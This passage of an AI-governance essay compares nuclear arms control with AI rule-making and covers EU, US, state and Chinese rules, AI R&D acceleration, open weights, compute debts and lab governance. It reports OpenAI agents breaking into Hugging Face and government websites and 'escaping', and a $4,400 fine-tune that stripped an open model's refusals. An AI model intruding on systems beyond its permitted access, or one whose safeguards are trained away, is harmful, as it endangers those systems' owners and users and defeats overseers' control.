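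Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more of them add little, which gives rivals a natural stopping point. They saw no similar plateau in the value of AI capability. The danger of nuclear weapons was also obvious after Hiroshima, while many risks of advanced AI remain theoretical until something goes wrong.

Governments also had more time to negotiate over nuclear weapons than they may have with AI. Seven years passed between the first American and the first British test, and the date in the treaty fell 21 years after Hiroshima. Negotiators could spend years on a definition, and it would still describe the same kind of weapon when they finished. A definition of dangerous AI might be out of date before governments had ratified it.

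Some differences from the nuclear case favour control of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed. Companies and universities have also published much of the science behind AI, so officials can start thinking about it early, which almost nobody outside the small, secret bomb project could do with nuclear weapons in 1944.

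The comparison is also limited because there was only one Baruch Plan. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often such attempts succeed and treats every success rate as equally likely. One failure should lower their estimate of the next attempt's chance of success from one half to one third. If they think AI differs greatly from the bomb, the estimate should fall less.

In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and officially proposed to give it up, though on terms the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. This one case disproves the claim that no country would ever make such an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe recommended learning more from how officials formed and changed their beliefs than from the final outcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample to the idea that control is impossible once a dangerous technology exists. Five countries had already armed themselves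 by then, and most others still accepted inspections, although the five kept their weapons.

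## The order in which AI capabilities and AI rules have arrived

Baruch presented the American plan for nuclear control 11 months after the first atomic test. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 11 months later President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The Baruch Plan never took effect, while Biden's order was in force for less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it.

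Counting from the release of ChatGPT, the main rules for such models began in this order:

| Rule | Start | Months after ChatGPT | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: security review and registration of public chatbots | 15 August 2023 | 8 | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| US: order to report safety tests | 30 October 2023 | 11 | Commerce Department, until January 2025 |
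| EU: duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 | European Commission, with fines from August 2026 |
| California: published safety frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | 37 | State attorney general |
| US: federal vetting before release | 2 June 2026 | 42 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| US: outside auditors under the White House Accord | 31 December 2026 | 49 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
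| New York: safety plans and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | 49 | State attorney general |

ChatGPT is only one possible starting point. OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-3, to software developers since June 2020, and counting from then would add about 30 months to every row.

The first AI rule in the United States was also the easiest to remove, because it was an executive order, which a president can issue without Congress and the next president can cancel the same way. The European and Californian laws took much longer to pass, but nobody has repealed them. China's rules came early and have lasted, perhaps because no opposition party could take office and withdraw them. These are too few cases to establish a pattern, but it is one to watch for.

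### Europe's early start

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. On paper, Europe therefore had rules on the way before the technology arrived. But the proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It would ban a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and leave most others alone. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can screen job applications and write software.

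Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act during the negotiations and published the finished law in July 2024. All makers of such models must document them, and makers of the most powerful must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The early start helped in one way, by giving European legislators a bill to which they could add the chapter. The US Congress had no such bill and has still not passed a general law on these models.

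The high-risk duties from the original proposal have been postponed. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

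The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, but the amendment that delayed its high-risk duties took only eight. A company that builds a hiring system will have to meet those duties 79 months after the Commission proposed them, instead of 63.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the EU's AI Office could still begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

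The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the Office's officials to enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and demand access to its AI systems. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, among others. A company that refuses an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban, which applies from December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

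The same amendment delayed some rules and tightened others. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argued that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only bought itself time instead of fixing this. If that is right, the categories drafted in 2021 have proved more durable than the deadlines. Companies still have to check whether their product is on a list of high-risk uses that officials first drew up before ChatGPT existed.

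### Washington's orders and promises

American federal policy began with promises from seven companies, which agreed in July 2023 to test their models before release and share information about risks. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called this a step towards an executive order and a bipartisan law. President Biden issued the order that October, but Congress did not pass the law.

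CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Biden's order required companies to share safety results but otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and that Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Sixteen months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday.

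PPC Land pointed out that both orders rest on the same idea, that the government should be able to see powerful models before the public does. An earlier draft of Trump's order allowed 90 days for the review, but the White House shortened this to 30 after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. The details of the review are confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the president to publish them.

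The return of federal review suggests that revoking Biden's order had a partly temporary effect. The Trump administration had campaigned against such oversight but returned to it once models became capable enough to worry security officials. Perhaps any administration would have done so, in which case Biden's order made little lasting difference either. Unlike Biden's order, however, Trump's is voluntary for developers.

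The next step was the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, make a team responsible for this, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually pursues companies for breaking public promises.

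The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met officials again. They agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board review by 31 January too. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

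Each company will have to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter. But the company pays the auditor and writes the standards, so it could also require only what it already does. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board and not to any public authority, which Görgen (2026) objected to in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

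### The states and the fight over federal override

In the United States, only states have passed laws that bind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

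Neither state can block a company from releasing a model. They can punish a developer that conceals an incident or breaks its own published rules, but a $1 million fine is small for companies of this size.

Congress could still override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) has since proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, but Congress has not enacted it. Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with states filling the gap, mostly through narrower laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

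Order may matter a good deal here. If no state had acted, a federal law without a regulator would have taken nothing away. Now it would cancel existing protections, and their defenders can ask what they would get in return. The Senate vote suggests that this makes it harder to override state laws, though many senators also dislike federal interference with the states on principle.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. As with deepfakes and copyright, an older law made for another purpose was among the first to apply.

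### International bodies

China requires companies to register chatbots and pass a security review before offering them to the public, so officials can keep a product off the market. The review largely covers political content and serves the ruling party as well as consumers, so establishing a powerful regulator early does not necessarily give citizens more power. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

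In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the meeting can discuss it, but neither can give orders to a company or a government. In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI. MeriTalk described the declaration as non-binding and a sign of a wider shift towards voluntary safety measures.

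On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. This order might stop developers from playing one country off against another, but Britain would then negotiate about independent checks without a law that lets it carry them out at home.

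Most countries had little part in any of this. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* examined 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with their national AI strategies, and found that all of them presented AI as a means of development. The risks they discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy and job losses, and they seldom mentioned concentrated power or dependence on foreign technology. The governments may also have promised more in their strategies than they can carry out. These countries adopt AI first and receive rules later, largely from elsewhere.

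### How fast capability moved

While governments negotiated, AI began to speed up its own development. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, an index that combines many tests, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5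 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

These figures depend on the method, and other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tailored to such tests than its rivals' models. Even so, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

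Because of the acceleration, models improve more during any delay in a rule. The EU postponed its high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. In that time, models would improve as much as they used to in 22 months if progress were 1.4 times as fast as before, or in 30 months if it were 1.9 times as fast. If the 1.9 rate held for the 39 months it took to make the AI Act, models would improve as much as they used to in 74 months.

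The research group Epoch AI covers the whole industry with a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about four months.

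The two indices show how quickly a rule about capability goes out of date, which is only part of what the argument about institutional order requires. They don't measure power. A ministry's dependence on a model can grow after the model has stopped improving, or stay the same while the model gains five points.

### Who decided that a threshold had been crossed

Anthropic has a safety policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, along with a plausible case that AI is the cause. Writing a threshold in advance is an attempt to set the rule before the capability arrives. Events in 2026 show how such a rule works when the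 company that wrote it also interprets it.

In May, METR (2026) found that a risk report Anthropic had published in February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from data in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

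METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

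If METR's suspicion is correct, almost four months passed between the crossing and the announcement, a shorter delay than for any law in the table. But no government set the threshold, judged whether the company had crossed it or decided what should follow. California's law comes closest to giving a government that role. It requires large developers to summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it does not let the state stop the research.

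METR had access only because Anthropic granted it, and the company could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere. Soviet officials faced a similar problem in 1946, when inspections that reassured the Americans would also have shown them which sites to target. An inspector with legal powers and a duty of secrecy could see such evidence without publishing it, but the United States has no such inspector for AI.

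### How often forecasters underestimated the speed

Legislators have to guess how capable AI will be when a law takes effect. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, though slightly.

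Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected the best model to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of the year. By September the best result was 94 per cent.

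An error in forecasting when an AI capability will arrive can cause a rule to come after the capability instead of before it. Suppose a parliament expects a dangerous capability in four years and needs three years to pass a law. If it starts now, it should finish a year early. But if the capability arrives in two years, the law will be a year late, even though the parliament kept to its schedule.

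Todd's forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so they are not independent. One unexpected burst of progress would make nearly all of them too low, and forecasters who now correct for that might guess too high. The forecasts also concern test scores and revenue, which are easier to measure than job losses or governments' dependence on AI. Still, over this period, lawmakers who believed the companies' own predictions would have done better than those who dismissed them as salesmanship.

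### Whether early templates stick

The best evidence that early choices last is the spread of safety frameworks, a type of document that AI companies invented. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy listing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company would adopt if its models acquired them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for one, and California made them compulsory in a law that Governor Newsom signed two years after Anthropic published its first version.

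Increasing returns could explain this. Developers had already paid to write the documents and train staff to use them, so a law that required them met less resistance than one that required something new. Each government that adopted the idea gave the next a precedent. But the frameworks might also have spread because they were sensible, and there is no way to test whether legislators would have reached the same idea without them.

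Whichever explanation is right, the template leaves developers with the power to decide which capabilities count as dangerous and how much safety is enough. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. The bill Newsom vetoed would have given the state more to enforce. Companies can also change their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it adopted a new version in July 2026, so only the format and the companies' right to fill it in have lasted.

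Companies are now also offering templates for federal law. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out a blueprint for national rules, justified partly by early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Its main requirements include evaluations for severe risks, comparable public reports, outside audits and a condition that companies must meet before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that this list is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, two companies cannot produce comparable reports until somebody decides what both will measure. If Congress enacted the whole list at once, the audits could satisfy the law but reveal very little.

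Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July and are due to launch it by early 2027. If it opens before any public regulator exists, later legislators may find it easiest to refer to its standards, as legislators did with the frameworks.

The record also includes early rules that clearly did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, and the EU postponed its deadlines within eight months. In both cases, officials undid or delayed a duty that cost companies money before many companies had built their business around it. The frameworks lasted where they matched what companies were already doing. On this evidence, early arrangements are more likely to survive if they suit the developers, as Capoccia and Kelemen's emphasis on powerful actors would suggest. However, the evidence covers only three years, and a single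 change of government could overturn this pattern.

### The case for waiting

Many in the industry see early rules as the greater danger. Sacks wrote shortly before the June order that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN. Leach found the same position in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, supported by three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies have to lead if AI is to reflect American values. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked them not to hold back small companies and researchers.

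Leach saw a contradiction in the industry's description of AI as both unstoppable and too fragile for anything but light regulation. The two claims are consistent if the industry means that AI will arrive anyway but America could lose its lead. But that argument is about which country's companies come out ahead, and it gives citizens of any country little reason to want those companies unsupervised.

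The EU's experience provides a better argument for waiting. Its officials wrote a careful proposal in 2021 that hardly considered the kind of AI that would be most important within two years. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, similarly said in September 2026 that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a House task force on AI. If rules go out of date this quickly, a government that waits will write better ones.

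At the hearings, IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended "precision regulation", which would govern specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The European Commission had proposed something similar in 2021, but general-purpose models made that part of its proposal outdated. A rule giving inspectors access to any sufficiently powerful model would have aged better than a list of uses.

Waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime, and AI companies now hold much of the relevant evidence. Because Anthropic agreed to an assessment, the American public learned that the company's progress had roughly doubled, but the public still cannot see most of the data behind that figure. A legislature could postpone every restriction and still establish a right of inspection now, so that it knows more when it decides.

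### Whether global rules need a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Governments would then act after the harm, as they did with nuclear weapons, because too few of them see a reason to give anything up beforehand.

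In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Australia's public health system, and in July other OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI agents also gained access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator, which the company did not notice until outside researchers found out. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The White House Accord followed less than three weeks later.

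These incidents seem to have led to action. An administration that opposed federal legislation on AI obtained safety promises from six companies within about three months of the Hugging Face attack. But the promises were American, voluntary and close to what the companies were already planning among themselves. Görgen complained that the arrangement settled who would have authority over the models before it settled how to contain them, and gave that authority to the companies whose agents had escaped.

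Chatham House could reply that a few intrusions are not the kind of crisis it had in mind. That may be so, but the argument is then hard to test, because any event that fails to produce global rules can count as too small. Even a large crisis can make governments want rules without making them trust one another. Hiroshima was large enough by any standard, and it led to a serious proposal within a year but no agreement.

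It also leaves little time to draft anything, so negotiators tend to use what somebody has already prepared. In September 2026 that was the companies' own programme of internal controls and auditors they chose themselves. If a larger crisis comes, the Manchester Compact might matter more than its lack of legal force suggests, provided that governments have by then agreed on the details and trained people to carry out the checks. The compact would not help if the crisis were a coup, or AI systems that no government could still switch off.

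## Technical and corporate choices that are becoming costly to reverse

A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Most of the other choices AI companies are making are harder to reverse than an executive order but easier to reverse than the release of a model's weights. How long they last will depend on how much it would cost to undo them, who would pay, and whether the cost keeps growing.

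### Publishing a model's weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. A developer who later discovers that the model is dangerous can take down the original file but not the copies, so no amount of money would undo the release. The people it harms may have had no say in the decision to release it.

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that it took an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

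One developer's decision to withhold a dangerous ability is effective only until another developer publishes it. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report on Chinese models. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks unaided, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

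If six developers have the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. That chance rises with every additional developer that gains the ability.

The harm from a release may still fade, because a model becomes less useful to attackers once software companies have repaired the flaws it can find. However, many organisations go years without updating their software. Open weights also protect users against one kind of dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. A government that feared its main AI supplier might want such a model because the developer cannot withdraw it, which is also why security officials fear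 it.

### American companies and Chinese models

The two House chairmen compared Chinese AI models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models would also take several years and billions of taxpayers' dollars.

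The "years" come from the experience with Huawei. For AI models themselves, the chairmen wrote that replacing adapted versions "can take months of work", and their own evidence suggests that even months would be unusual. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system, but that it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately.

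*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* proposes that AI becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. By that standard, one of the Chinese AI systems DoorDash used was infrastructure, and the many others were only tools. Airbnb may be more dependent, because its customised Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

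Finding the Chinese models inside products could be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the previous year, but download figures do not show where the models ended up. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. Such a list would be easiest to compile now, because every renamed copy makes the search longer.

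A ban would also keep costing companies money after they switched. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less than the leading ones. At that ratio, a company that spends $100,000 a year on a cheap model would pay $5 million a year for a leading one. A good American open-weight model would remove much of this cost, but the best one ranked only tenth in the comparison the chairmen used, behind six Chinese models.

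Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either step could make relying on Chinese models more expensive. But an industry figure told Fortune (2026) in July that companies were trying different models for different tasks, not switching entirely to Chinese ones.

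Leadership also changes quickly. In 2024 Meta had the best-known open-weight models, but by August 2026 Fortune (2026) considered China clearly ahead. In the market for closed models, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45 per cent that quarter, so the slowdown is evidence of competition but not of customers leaving in large numbers.

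A company that tests and installs a new model every few months can switch developers at little extra cost. Increasing returns should therefore be weak where a model only answers questions or drafts text. They should be stronger where a company has trained a model on its own data or built a larger system around its behavior, as DoorDash once did. Replacing a model also leaves its past work in place. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and a company could quickly replace such a model but still have the code it wrote.

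### Commitments to chips and data centres

Customers can switch models easily partly because others have paid for the computers. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The total includes long leases, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts at $417 billion.

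About $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs from its November share offering and a private sale of shares. With no other income, that would cover about 20 months of payments at this rate.

These commitments make it more expensive to slow down. If a government stopped companies from training more powerful models for six months, Anthropic would still owe about $35 billion for that period. It would lose less than that, because it could use the computers to serve customers or rent them to others. But a company with few fixed payments could accept the same rule much more easily, so a limit on training would have cost the industry less before it signed these contracts.

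Borrowing can raise the cost further. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, a form of debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9 per cent a year, $1 billion of postponed rent becomes $1.54 billion after five years. Rijo also found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Such targets would put that funding at risk in a slowdown, even if no rent were due.

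The same few companies supply Anthropic, lend to it and own shares in it. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of its stock and Google 13.4 per cent. Seven companies bought shares in the private sale, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. A sixth was part of TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Zinner noted that the contracts give suppliers rights over financing and unpaid rent, but found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

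Jedlička expects that people whose income depends on AI, including employees, suppliers and service companies, could form a political bloc to defend it. Shareholders would probably join them. Jedlička also expects those who lose work or autonomy to organise, so the first bloc would not necessarily win even if it grew.

Chips lose their value much faster than most infrastructure. In their accounts for 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of a server over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for some of its machines. Buildings and power connections last for decades. If a company doubles its spending on chips each year and retires each chip after six years, chips bought in the last two years will account for about 76 per cent of what it spent on those in use. A government that set conditions on new chips could therefore influence most of the fleet within two years.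 An early choice of supplier can matter for longer than the chips themselves, because engineers write software for one kind of chip and the next order tends to go to the same company.

### OpenAI's nonprofit after the restructuring

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed governing bodies to restrain themselves before they had raised most of their money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a company to attract investors in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything beyond the caps.

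OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the directors had the de jure power to dismiss him, but the employees had de facto power because the company was worth little without them. Many employees also owned stakes in the company that they would soon be able to sell at a high price.

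In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control in return for shares. It dropped this plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. Under the October 2025 agreement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The agreement also replaced the profit caps with a stake for the Foundation of about 26 per cent of the company, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises very steeply.

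The Foundation therefore kept the right to appoint directors after the investment arrived, but the limit on private profit was removed. That limit would have mattered most if AI proved transformative, since only extraordinary profits could have reached it. Restoring it would now be very expensive, because the owners of the 74 per cent of the company that the Foundation did not hold would expect compensation. Their stake was worth $370 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and the cost of compensating them rises with the share price.

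The Foundation's remaining powers have not yet been seriously tested. When the agreement took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so a dispute between the two boards would have involved mostly the same people on both sides. The agreement could also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) in June that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure hindered a share offering at a good price.

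### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after the share offering

Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. As Anthropic explained when it introduced the Trust in 2023, this power would grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money. Since then, the company has added other kinds of shares with different powers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes:

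| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors and others | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

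The Trust chooses four of the seven directors. A majority of a board can normally dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a product, so those four directors could stop a dangerous model if they agreed. The Trust cannot give that order itself, and it has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the company's charter usually needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the founders can block either, and so can the Trust's directors.

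The Trust can also be overruled. Its original design let a large majority of shareholders change its rules without its consent, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In October 2026, the LessWrong writer loops found no way in the company's public charter to override the Trust without its consent (*Anthropic's corporate structure*). Any such method had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was private. Mowshowitz concluded from the share offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

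So far, investors have not gained voting control of Anthropic. Amazon, Google and the seven companies in the private sale hold shares without a general vote, and the Trust kept its board majority through the largest share offering on record. The founders gained the most. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. They now hold a majority of the general vote regardless of how many shares they own, and a charter amendment to remove it would need their consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise cannot be amended without the consent of the five recognised nuclear powers.

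OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that employees would matter most in a crisis. If the Trust's directors dismissed a founder, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and could vote with the founders to overrule the Trust. The directors would have to weigh any plan to delay a model against $70.7 billion of payments due within a year. They might still act, but doing so would take more courage than when the company was small. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

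### What one model passes on to the next

Early technical and governance decisions may also leave lasting traces in how later models behave. Jedlička calls such decisions "foundational imprints". Examples include the texts that developers train a model on, the rules they teach it about whose instructions to follow, and the refusal of some Chinese models to discuss sensitive political subjects. Jedlička proposes the concept but does not test how long such traces last.

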